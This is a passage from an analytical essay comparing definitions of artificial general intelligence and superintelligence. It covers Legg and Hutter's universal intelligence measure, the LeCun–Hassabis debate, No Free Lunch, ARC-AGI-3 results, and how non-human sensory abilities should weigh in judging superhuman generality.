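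Legg and Hutter reviewed one definition of intelligence, "the capacity to acquire capacity", which raises the question of whether a young child, who learns quickly but can't do much yet, is as intelligent as an adult. They think the answer depends on how long the agent gets to solve a problem. An agent that solves a hard problem immediately may only be drawing on experience. Solving it eventually may not show much either, because an agent could try a vast number of solutions until one worked. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

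In their formal version, the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends a perception, made up of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best guess is one, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, guessing two is right 64% of the time and guessing one is right only 32% of the time. An intelligent agent notices the bias after a while and changes its guess to two.

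An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*).

Here *π* is the agent and Υ (upsilon) is its score. The sum, Σ, runs over every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to at most 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in *μ*. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The term 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. A 10-bit program gives a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program gives a weight of about one in a million.

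Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The weights must still be unequal, because there are infinitely many environments and equal weights would add up to infinity.

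No program can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) presents a practical test that estimates the score by running agents in randomly generated environments.

A deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the language. A game might take 50 bits to describe in one language and 150 in another, which changes its weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. The formula therefore needs a reference machine, a particular computer whose language fixes all the lengths. As Genewein and colleagues explain, theorists often call this choice irrelevant in the limit, because any such machine can run an interpreter for any other at a fixed number of extra bits. They concede that the choice may matter in practice, and it can matter a great deal in theory too. Jan Leike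 and Hutter himself proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that, for any computable agent, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes. On such a machine, the shortest programs describe environments in which any departure from that agent's usual behaviour ends all reward. These machines are contrived, but there is no agreed way to tell a contrived machine from a natural one.

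### What a new sensor changes

Legg and Hutter choose the possible perceptions and actions before they score any agent, and the score adds up the agent's performance across environments. If engineers add an ultrasonic probe to a robot, they change what the robot perceives, so finding cracks with the probe and finding them without it count as two different environments. The robot does better in the first, but if the possible perceptions already included the probe's readings, its score stays the same because both environments were in the sum from the start.

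If the readings require new perceptions, the engineers have to redefine the whole set of environments. The robot then has separate scores for the new and old sets, and its results on the old tasks haven't changed. Either way, fitting the probe doesn't raise the robot's universal intelligence.

The ability to learn from the probe, unlike the probe itself, belongs to the agent. If two agents received the same thousands of echo traces, the one that learned to detect cracks from them would earn more reward. A system that can learn from many kinds of signal will therefore score higher than one that can only learn from pictures, even if no one connects a probe to it. This partly supports the learning view, since learning a skill from an unfamiliar sensor is evidence of a more general learner in a way that merely having the sensor is not.

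### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

In December 2025, two leading AI researchers argued publicly about whether people have general intelligence, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said on a podcast that the term makes no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised. He said the generality people see in themselves is an illusion. He gave chess as one example, saying people play it poorly because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

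Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he called brains "extremely general", because in theory their architecture can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said that both brains and AI foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses, are approximately Turing machines. People play chess imperfectly, but he found it more impressive that they had invented it, along with science and the 747.

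In the SAI paper, which appeared in February 2026, Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues deny confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in all computable environments, and Hassabis's general intelligence to mean adapting to any computable task with enough time and resources. They argue that people have neither, because their limited memory, time and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

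Hassabis's chess example suggests that human learning extends well beyond survival skills. People invented the game, wrote down its rules and built a machine that plays it better than any person, though they hadn't evolved to do any of these things. The example doesn't show that people can learn everything, and LeCun's reply requires only that human learning have some limit.

### Learning anything computable

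A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that follows simple rules and writes on a tape of unlimited length. Some Turing machines, called universal, can run any program. A patient person with a pencil and unlimited paper could do the same by following the instructions, and Turing had such a person in mind when he designed the machine. Hassabis's comparison is correct to this extent.

But learning a program means arriving at a suitable one from data, which is different from running it. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but it doesn't find cracks until someone installs software for finding them. No single system could learn everything computable. For any computer program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, there is a sequence in which every digit is the opposite of what the program predicts. A computer can generate this sequence by running the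 predictor and switching each answer, so the sequence is computable. Yet the predictor gets every digit wrong, however long it runs. Legg gave a version of this argument in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006).

Nobody needs to predict such a perverse sequence, and Hassabis spoke of what an architecture can learn, not of one particular learner. He may have meant that for every computable task, some setting of the architecture's parameters would perform it. This is plausible for an unlimited architecture, but it doesn't mean that training would find that setting.

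"Enough time" can also mean an impractically long time. Suppose the right program is 100 bits long, and a system looks for it by trying every program of that length. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ of them, so at a billion a second the search would take some 40 trillion years, or about 3,000 times the age of the universe. If being able to learn something eventually were enough for generality, this search would be nearly as general as a brain, which is why Legg and Hutter refused to count eventual success as evidence of much intelligence.

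The reply that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems also has a weakness. Suppose a part has 50 yes-or-no features, and a rule assigns "crack" or "no crack" to every combination. A typical rule of this kind has no pattern, so the only way to write it down is to list the answer for each combination, which takes 2⁵⁰ bits, or about 140 terabytes. No brain could learn it, but neither could any other system of modest size, so it would be odd to call this a specifically human limitation. People's generality should be judged by how many patterned, useful tasks they can learn, and the fraction of all possible tasks they can learn is almost no guide to that.

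### The No Free Lunch theorem

Both sides of the dispute mention the No Free Lunch theorem, which is roughly that no learning method does better on average than any other if every possible problem is equally likely.

Suppose that parts are either thick or thin and either welded or unwelded, which gives four types. For each type, all the parts have a crack or none do. This makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible labellings. A learner sees the labels for three types and has to predict the fourth. Only two of the 16 labellings still fit:

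| Type of part | Label the learner has seen | First remaining labelling | Second remaining labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick, welded | Crack | Crack | Crack |
| Thick, unwelded | Crack | Crack | Crack |
| Thin, welded | No crack | No crack | No crack |
| Thin, unwelded | Not seen | Crack | No crack |

If all 16 labellings were equally likely at the start, the two that fit the three labels seen are equally likely now, so any prediction about the fourth type is right 50% of the time. A learner that sees both thick types crack and concludes that thickness causes cracks does no better than one that tosses a coin. This holds whichever three labels the learner sees.

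Majumdar (2026) uses results of this kind in *The Relativity of AGI* to argue that a learner can do well only by favouring some possibilities over others, so general learning is impossible without an assumption about which tasks will come up. Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to reject definitions of AGI that cover anything computable.

But the theorem assumes that every labelling is equally likely, so the examples a learner has seen contain no information about those it hasn't, and learning can't help. Suppose instead that at most one feature matters. Six labellings remain: all types crack, none do, only the thick ones do, only the thin ones, only the welded ones or only the unwelded ones. Any two of these differ for at least two types of part, so a learner that assumes at most one feature matters can always work out the fourth label from the other three.

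The assumption doesn't have to hold every time. If the labelling is one of the six simple ones 90% of the time and is drawn at random from all 16 otherwise, the same learner can use the simple rule whenever it fits and be right 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95% of the time.

The real world has a lot of this kind of structure. Nearby points usually resemble each other, the same causes recur, and most things don't depend on most other things. Micah Goldblum, Andrew Gordon Wilson and colleagues argued in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) that real datasets tend to have simple descriptions and that neural networks favour simple solutions. They found that networks designed for images could also learn regularities in unrelated kinds of data. This helps explain why similar networks can learn from photographs, radio echoes and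 sleep recordings.

The theorem also doesn't count against Legg and Hutter's formula, which gives simple environments more weight and so lets some agents score higher than others. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue against covering everything computable because a learner that divides a finite amount of energy between infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This is true if each task needs its own share, but learning one thing often helps with many others. A system that can learn any task also only has to learn the ones that come up. Legg and Hutter's formula sets no pass mark, so a system can have a respectable score without doing well in every environment.

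### Generality over which tasks

A learner's success depends on the tasks it faces, which is the part of the No Free Lunch argument that still holds. Majumdar bases a definition of AGI on this. Under it, anyone who calls a system an AGI must specify a family of tasks, how likely each task is, how to measure performance and what resources the system may use. The system must then meet several requirements, including competence across the family, fast adaptation to new tasks and some benefit from earlier ones.

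Generality is relative to the mix of tasks a system faces. A system that does one task well and another badly counts as general if only the first task ever comes up, but not if only the second does. This proof applies to any system with a weakness, including humans. A system can therefore guarantee good average performance on every possible mix of tasks only if it is good at every task.

Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can destroy a system's generality, but the proof supports only a weaker claim. Suppose the definition allows a system to fail at 5% of tasks, and the system currently fails at none. Changing 3% of the mix could make it fail at up to 3%, which is still allowed. Only a change larger than the remaining allowance can destroy its generality, so a system with a comfortable margin is much less fragile than Majumdar suggests.

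Generality can be relative and still meaningful. A car's fuel economy depends on the roads, but it is useful to know that one car uses less fuel than another on ordinary roads. LeCun and Hassabis can both be right, because people are very general over the sorts of problems that arise in human societies but very limited over all the problems a computer could generate. Genewein and colleagues mention the compromise of restricting the tasks to those of current and future human interest, or giving such tasks more weight.

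Whether the ultrasonic robot looks general depends almost entirely on the choice of tasks. A system that learns well from echoes looks general if many of the tasks come with echo data, but useless if all of them come as text.

### From learning ability to breadth

Even a learner that could acquire any skill on a long list might never have many of them at once. If each profession took 10,000 hours to learn, a person who studied 16 hours a day for 60 years could master only 35, although the same person could perhaps have learned any of several hundred.

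Machines are limited by more than time, because learning two tasks together can make a system worse at both. Goldfeder and colleagues point to this effect, known as negative transfer. For example, a network might have one parameter, *w*. Its error on one task is (*w* − 1)², which is lowest at *w* = 1, and its error on another is (*w* + 1)², which is lowest at *w* = −1. If the network has to do both, the best compromise is *w* = 0, with an error of 1 on each task, while two separate networks would have no error.

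Forgetting happens when the tasks come one after the other. Training on the first task moves *w* to 1, and training on the second then moves it to −1. The error on the first task is now 4, worse than with the compromise. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 by teaching a network to add one to small numbers. When they then taught it to add two, it quickly lost the ability to add one. Genewein and colleagues still list continual learning among the practical weaknesses of current models.

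A larger network can avoid the conflict by using different parameters for different tasks. Many large models do this by sending each input to only some of their parts. Goldfeder and colleagues take this as a sign that even apparently general models succeed by specialising internally. They may be right, but a system made of specialised parts, like the human brain, can still do many things. Its total capacity limits how much it can learn, but that capacity is large in today's models. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that a language model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a trillion parameters could hold about 250 gigabytes of facts.

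Some researchers expect learning ability to raise all other abilities together. They can point to human intelligence tests, on which people who do well at one kind of task tend to do well at others. Psychologists attribute this to a general factor, *g*. One definition in Legg and Hutter's survey describes intelligence as a factor that "runs through all types of performance". In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests and found that models that did well on one test usually did well on the rest.

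This pattern is real, but larger models usually train on more data about every subject, so their scores across subjects could rise together even if no skill helped with any other. Ilić and Gignac thought the common factor might reflect achievement rather than intelligence. There are clearer reasons to expect some skills to help with others. A system that learns to read can learn many other things from books, and one that learns to write programs can build its own tools. A good learner that acquires such skills early is likely to become capable in many areas.

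Copying makes this more likely for machines. Genewein and colleagues note that a computer can duplicate an AI system and everything it has learned, and that identical copies can share what they learn as they go. A thousand copies could each study a different profession, then pass on their training data or skills. Combining everything in one network could bring back the problem of conflicting tasks, but a group of specialised copies could be broad without this problem.

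Learning ability therefore doesn't guarantee breadth, but it makes breadth easy to reach if a machine has plenty of capacity, can keep its old skills, and faces tasks that have something in common. Similarly, musical talent alone doesn't enable someone to play thirty instruments, but a talented person with access to the instruments and enough time might well learn them all.

### Learning unfamiliar games

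ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that tests how efficiently a system learns something new. It comes from ARC Prize, a foundation that grew out of Chollet's work. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, a player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but is not told what the squares represent, what the actions do or how to win. People can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions taken on each level with the number taken by people who are also new to the game, and 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

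When ARC Prize released these games in March 2026, the best verified score by an AI model was 0.51%. By July it had risen to 7.78%. In September an OpenAI model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

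The table adds later scores from ARC Prize's list of results and standard scores that Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Player | Standard software | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

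Not every recent model does this well. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, solved 89% of the puzzles in the original ARC test but scored only 2.8% on the games. Evidently, a model that can solve a puzzle from a few examples can't always explore a game and work out its aim.

The gap between the two columns is largely due to memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier model's score tripled once it could keep its previous reasoning and condense long histories. Zeng and colleagues wrote software that makes a model express the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With this software, models that had done badly reached 99% on the public games without any change to their parameters. A person who forgot their conclusions every few minutes would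 also play badly, so it seems fair to let a model keep notes, but the score then measures the model and its software together.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats efficient use of actions as efficient learning. This is reasonable for a robot that has to cut open a part to check each guess, because every trial is expensive. But counting actions leaves out how much a system thinks between them. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, which would buy far more electricity than a human player needs. The score also leaves out priors, the other quantity in Chollet's formula. The designers tried to make priors more equal by building the games from basic ideas that people acquire early, such as objects and counting, but a model that has read a large part of the internet knows far more about games than a child does. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also warns that developers can train models specifically for a test once its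 format is familiar, as happened with earlier versions.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the results impressive but no proof of AGI, and predicted many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. Games with exact rules do suit current models, but the results are strong evidence that a machine can learn unfamiliar tasks from about as few trials as people need, an ability that used to be one of the main differences between people and machines.

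ARC-AGI-3 scores don't show that a machine can learn more than people can, because the benchmark contains only games that people can solve and sends every player a picture that people can see. A system that could also learn from magnetic fields or ultrasound would gain no advantage from that ability. A test of wider learning would need some tasks that people can't learn and another way to check the answers, such as cutting open parts that the system had inspected for hidden flaws with ultrasound.

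### The learner and the trained model

A definition based on learning could apply to a trained model or to the procedure that trained it. Genewein and colleagues compare training procedures with AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent with the highest possible universal intelligence. They add that comparing AIXI with a trained model would be fair only if AIXI first received the same training data.

Games like those in ARC-AGI-3 make the distinction less clear. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that doesn't train its parameters on the games it has to play. Its agents try short series of actions and record confirmed rules, rejected ideas and some reusable programs in files that they consult later. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Such a system learns in the ordinary sense of the word, although it stores what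 it learns in files and its network stays the same.

The definitions differ in how they deal with this:

| Definition | What it applies to | Which tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's educable system | A working system that people can still teach | Paid human jobs |
| Chollet's | Anything that acquires skills, with its prior knowledge taken into account | A stated scope, usually human |
| Legg and Hutter's | An agent's whole behaviour, starting with its first perception | All computable environments |
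| SAI | An agent that acquires skills quickly | All human tasks, and other useful ones |

Legg and Hutter's formula can apply to either an untrained learner or a trained model. In their framework, an agent is a rule that chooses an action based on everything that has happened so far. Both a trained model that takes notes and a training procedure that starts from random parameters and learns as it goes fit this definition. They would get different scores, because the trained model starts with a great deal of knowledge, while the training procedure has to earn rewards as it learns. So "the intelligence of GPT-6" could refer to the score of either the trained model or its training procedure.

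SAI is harder to classify. Goldfeder and colleagues offer AlphaFold as a model of successful specialisation, but the finished AlphaFold predicts protein structures and doesn't learn other tasks. A team of engineers did the adapting, using a collection of training methods. If SAI means a machine that adapts by itself, AlphaFold is an example of what such a machine might produce.

The ultrasonic robot may or may not be able to learn. If its makers fix its parameters before they sell it and give it no way to keep notes, it can't learn, and it isn't generally intelligent by any of these definitions, however many cracks it finds. The software that trained it, which stays at the factory, can't find a crack until someone gives it echoes and the correct answers, but it might learn to read X-rays next. If learning is what makes intelligence general, the software is a better candidate for general intelligence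 than the robot.

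## Whether superhuman general intelligence needs human-level breadth

Most well-known definitions of AGI and ASI require breadth, so they exclude both the ultrasonic robot and the software that trained it, neither of which can do many of the things people do. These definitions differ on which people set the required level of performance and how much of the human range a machine has to cover.

### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

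*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Versatility is breadth, and proficiency is how well the system does each thing. The paper measures both using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and working out which scores tend to rise and fall together. It scores an AI on ten broad abilities from the theory, for up to ten points each, and counts only a total of 100 as AGI.

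| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are now old, but they were still the only two listed on the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues in August 2026. Newer models would probably score higher, at least in on-the-spot reasoning, since some of them learn the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 about as efficiently as people do.

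Each ability is worth at most ten points, however good a system is at it. A model that surpassed every living mathematician would get the same ten points as an adult who remembers some calculus. The total therefore can't show that a system is superhuman, and a new sense doesn't raise it.

### What a blind adult would score

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and movement because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". But two of their ten abilities are seeing and hearing, and several of the others include visual tasks. Consider a well-educated adult who has been blind from birth and reads braille. If the items listed under each ability count equally, this person loses about 15 points:

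| Part of the test | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Visual processing, all of it | 10.0 |
| Visual working memory, one of four kinds | 2.5 |
| Recalling visual designs, one of nine memory tasks | 1.1 |
| Sketching quickly, one of six fluency tasks worth five points together | 0.8 |
| Moving a pointer on a screen, one of ten speed tasks | 1.0 |
| Total | 15.4 |

That leaves a blind person with a score of about 85%. Someone who was also deaf, like Helen Keller, would lose another 12.5 points for auditory processing and auditory working memory, and would score about 72%. Under a literal reading of the definition, neither person reaches the level of general intelligence.

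Nobody believes this, and the definition is meant for machines. Psychologists who test blind people often use only the verbal parts of an intelligence test. If examiners did the same here and rescaled the result, the blind adult would get 100%. They could reasonably do this for a machine without a camera or microphone too, though it wouldn't always raise the score much. Leaving out the two sensory abilities raises GPT-4's score only from 27% to 34% (27 points out of 80), because most of what it lacked was unrelated to sight or hearing.

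An ability shouldn't be dropped from the list just because some intelligent person lacks it. Henry Molaison couldn't form lasting memories of events, yet he did well on an IQ test, so dropping every such ability would mean dropping memory storage too. It might even remove most of the list, and the fact that people can do without any one of these abilities doesn't show that a mind could do without most of them at once.

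If blindness leaves an adult's general intelligence intact, then gaining the ability to sense ultrasound shouldn't by itself make anyone's general intelligence superhuman. Someone who accepts the first claim but rejects the second would have to explain why an extra sense matters more than a missing one.

### Levels and degrees of generality

Morris and colleagues (2023) rate AI systems separately on how well they perform and how widely. An "emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" system matches the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow version and a general version. AlphaFold is therefore superhuman narrow AI, and so is a robot that finds cracks better than any human inspector. A system counts as artificial superintelligence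 (ASI) only if it outperforms everyone across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. A comparison with everyone would set a very low bar, since the median person can't translate Japanese or write software at all. If nobody has a skill, there is no group to compare the machine with. Morris and colleagues reply that a system with such a skill outperforms all humans by definition, and they suggest that an ASI might decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals. In their scheme, an ASI would have these skills in addition to a wide range of human ones, so a machine that could only communicate with animals would still be narrow.

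Some systems are neither clearly "narrow" nor clearly "general", such as a robot that inspects pipes, reads X-rays and drives itself between sites. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel treat generality as a matter of degree. They rate it separately from an agent's autonomy, its power to affect its surroundings and the complexity of its goals. On this kind of scale, each new kind of task the robot can do makes it somewhat more general, even if the task depends on unfamiliar sensors. But the scale still needs a threshold at which a system is general enough to compare with people.

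### A whole research field as the human baseline

Genewein and colleagues use AGI to mean a system that reaches the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They use ASI to mean a system that is superhuman across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest, compared with large groups of experts rather than individuals.

They propose a baseline of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology and knowledge of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform the experts in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, this means outperforming 200,000 person-years of work in perhaps a year or less.

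The date is there because people become more capable as their tools improve, which raises the "human level". Without a cutoff, people could match an ASI at any task by building their own ASI to do it. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter standard, human obsolescence, under which a system would count as an ASI if it did as well alone as with help from a large group of people. They decided against it partly because the name suggests that people would no longer matter, although someone would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile.

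Very few skills count as superhuman on the 2010 baseline merely because people lack the right sensor. Engineers in 2010 had ultrasonic probes, thermal cameras, radar and magnetometers, as well as computers to process the signals. The crack-finding robot would have to compete with an organisation that could design new probes and write its own software, and the organisation might well win.

The baseline is harder to apply when a task has a deadline. For example, twenty thousand experts can't jointly return a table tennis ball. Genewein and colleagues define the group's performance as the best result people could achieve, whether through one person or many, so the comparison might be with the world's best player. But the experts could also spend ten years building a table tennis robot. The 2010 limit rules out building an ASI first, but it doesn't obviously rule out building a specialised machine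 and counting its performance as their own.

A large group of experts may also achieve less than its size suggests. PhilGoetz, commenting on *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's book, used four lists of important advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science is organised, arguing that no community can absorb most of what its members produce. Another commenter thought earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. If PhilGoetz is right, adding experts raises the bar for ASI only slightly, though the baseline assumes that these experts are well coordinated.

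### Bostrom's forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This definition requires breadth, but quality superintelligence, one of the three forms he describes, seems not to. *Superintelligence 5* summarises a quality superintelligence as one that can do intellectual tasks that are beyond people in practice, but may be no better or faster than people at the tasks they can do. In the same summary, the other two forms are speed superintelligence, which does what a person does but faster, and collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller minds working together and is best at jobs that divide into parts.

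This last description seems to fit the ultrasonic robot, which does something people can't and is no better at anything else. But Bostrom explains quality by comparing people with other animals, and people who have a particular cognitive ability with people who lack it. A chimpanzee sees and hears about as well as a person, so a lack of signals doesn't explain why it can't learn algebra. Dogs have a far better sense of smell than people, but that doesn't make them more intelligent. A quality superintelligence would therefore need processing-limited skills, which people lack even when they have the evidence. It would also need a big advantage, because Bostrom's definition requires it to be "vastly qualitatively smarter" than a human mind.

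Bostrom's general definition and his quality form are consistent if a domain includes more than familiar tasks. Otherwise, a system could hardly surpass people in virtually all domains without being better at what they already do. Physics, for example, includes problems that nobody has solved. A system that could solve them would surpass people in physics even if it did routine calculations no better than a student, and it could surpass people in many other domains in the same way. A system that surpassed people only in ultrasonic inspection would not meet the general definition, because that is a single domain.

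A system might also gain breadth later. *Superintelligence 5* explains that the three forms of superintelligence have different "direct reach", meaning that each is best at different tasks, but the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually produce the others. This argument works for a system that can do research and engineering, but not for a robot that can only interpret echoes, because the robot has no way of building the abilities it lacks.

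### Three meanings of "superhuman"

A system could be called superhuman if it does every human task better than people, does better than people on a weighted average of tasks, or can do something no person can. The same machine can meet some of these standards but not others.

Suppose there are four human tasks and two that no person can do, each scored from 0 to 1. A person scores 1 on each human task and 0 on the others. A machine scores 0.5 on each human task and 1 on the others. The machine isn't better at every human task, since it is worse at all four, but it can do two things that no person can. On an equally weighted average, the two tie:

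person: (4 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 6 = 4/6

machine: (4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) / 6 = 4/6.

Adding four more non-human tasks, on which the machine also scores 1 and the person 0, breaks the tie:

| Non-human tasks on the list | Person's average | Machine's average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Two | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Six | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The machine and the person are the same in every row. If *w* is the share of the total weight given to non-human tasks, the person's average is 1 − *w* and the machine's is 0.5 + 0.5*w*. The machine's average is higher whenever *w* is more than one third.

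The other two standards don't need weights, but each has its own problem. If a machine must be better than humans at every human task, a single exception, such as folding laundry, would disqualify one that was far ahead on all the others. That is why definitions usually say "most" or "virtually all" tasks. Someone then has to decide how many exceptions to allow and whether some tasks are too important to be exceptions, which brings back the problem of weights.

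Being able to do something that no person can is too easy a standard to meet. An ordinary laptop meets it by multiplying two 100-digit numbers within a second. Almost any improvement on human performance also counts as a new ability if the task is described precisely enough. For example, inspectors can find cracks, but perhaps none can find 90% of cracks that are 0.9 millimetres deep.

A system's breadth can also be superhuman when none of its individual skills are. Genewein and colleagues say that a system that matched human experts across a broad set of tasks, but did not exceed them, would arguably be a kind of superintelligence, between their AGI and ASI. Some human expert could match it on any given task, but no person is an expert in medicine, law, engineering and several hundred other fields, so its average performance across those fields would be far higher than any one person's.

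### Who sets the weights

Psychologists' tests can't provide weights for non-human skills. The list of abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory comes from differences between people's test scores. If nobody has an ability, such as hearing 5 MHz echoes, everyone scores zero, so it could never appear on the list, however useful it was.

If generality is measured by counting tasks, the test's designer can change a system's score a lot by grouping the tasks differently. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, measures generality as the share of task families in which a system reaches a set standard. By default all families have equal weight. If ultrasonic inspection is one family out of ten, a machine that can only do ultrasonic inspection covers 10%. If the designer splits inspection into six families, for pipes, rails, welds and so on, the same machine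 covers six out of fifteen, or 40%.

The market could set the weights instead, as in Nilsson's test of how many paid jobs machines can do. But no job requires a skill that no person has, so such a skill would have no weight until a machine had it, though it might then turn out to be very valuable. Genewein and colleagues mention tasks of "current and future human interest", which would allow for such skills, but nobody can list the future tasks.

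How the scores are combined can matter more than the weights. Chojecki uses a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and so penalises lopsided systems. If a system scores 100% on nine equally weighted abilities and 10% on the tenth, the ordinary average is 91%, but the geometric mean is only 79%. A single score of zero makes the whole result zero. By this rule, GPT-5's overall score on the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues would have been zero, because it got no points for storing memories.

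The same rule can give people a score of zero once the list includes non-human tasks. In the example with four human tasks and two others, the person scores zero on the two others, so their geometric mean is zero, while the machine's is 0.63. People would therefore have no general ability according to a method intended to catch lopsided machines. The method gives sensible results only for abilities that every general intelligence ought to have, and the dispute is over whether any non-human ability is one of these.

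There seems to be no neutral set of weights, but researchers can publish a system's whole profile and say how the conclusion depends on the weights. For example, they could report that the machine is ahead if non-human tasks make up more than a third of the total weight. That statement is clear, testable and more useful than a single score.

### Four systems compared

Four systems make the differences between the definitions easier to see. Three of them are imaginary:

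- a sensor platform that has learned dozens of skills from ultrasound, radio, magnetic fields and X-rays, but has the language of a small child and can't plan more than a step or two ahead
- an android with average human abilities and one new sense, for magnetic fields
- a fast learner that starts from random parameters and knows nothing yet, but could learn any human skill from a tenth of the experience a person needs.

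The last is a frontier model of late 2026, one of the most capable systems available. Genewein and colleagues report that such models have, at high cost, proved that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. The models have also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Yet Genewein and colleagues say that current models are "not yet general enough" for AGI, because their abilities are uneven.

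| Standard | Sensor platform | Android with magnetic sense | Fast learner, untrained | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Nearly | No | Probably not |
| AGI, Genewein and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Disputed |
| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Bostrom, virtually all domains | No | No | No | No |
| Bostrom, quality superintelligence | Doubtful | No | No | Perhaps in mathematics |
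| Better at every human task | No | No | No | No |
| Higher weighted average than a typical person | Depends on weights | Yes | No | Probably, for cognitive tasks |
| Can do something no unaided person can | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The sensor platform has the most unusual abilities, but it doesn't qualify under any definition that requires breadth. It isn't a quality superintelligence either if trained people could do as well when shown its readings on a screen.

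The android is a more interesting test of the learning view. It matches a typical person at every human task and also has a magnetic sense, so its average is higher under any weighting that counts that sense. If that were enough for superhuman general intelligence, an average person with an implanted compass would also qualify. It makes more sense to require a large advantage across many tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues set their standard at a well-educated adult, who knows more than an average one, so the android only "nearly" meets it.

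The fast learner fails every test in the table, though it would rank highest under definitions based on learning, such as Chollet's. The tests all measure what a system can do when it is tested, and after a year of training the fast learner might pass most of them. Anyone who chose which systems to watch by breadth alone would have ignored it until then.

The entry is "disputed" because people disagree about what current models can do and about what the standard requires. Chen and colleagues think current language models can already do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. Those who disagree usually point to tasks that the models do unreliably. It isn't clear how many such failings a system can have and still match the median person on "most" cognitive tasks.

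### Why breadth might be necessary

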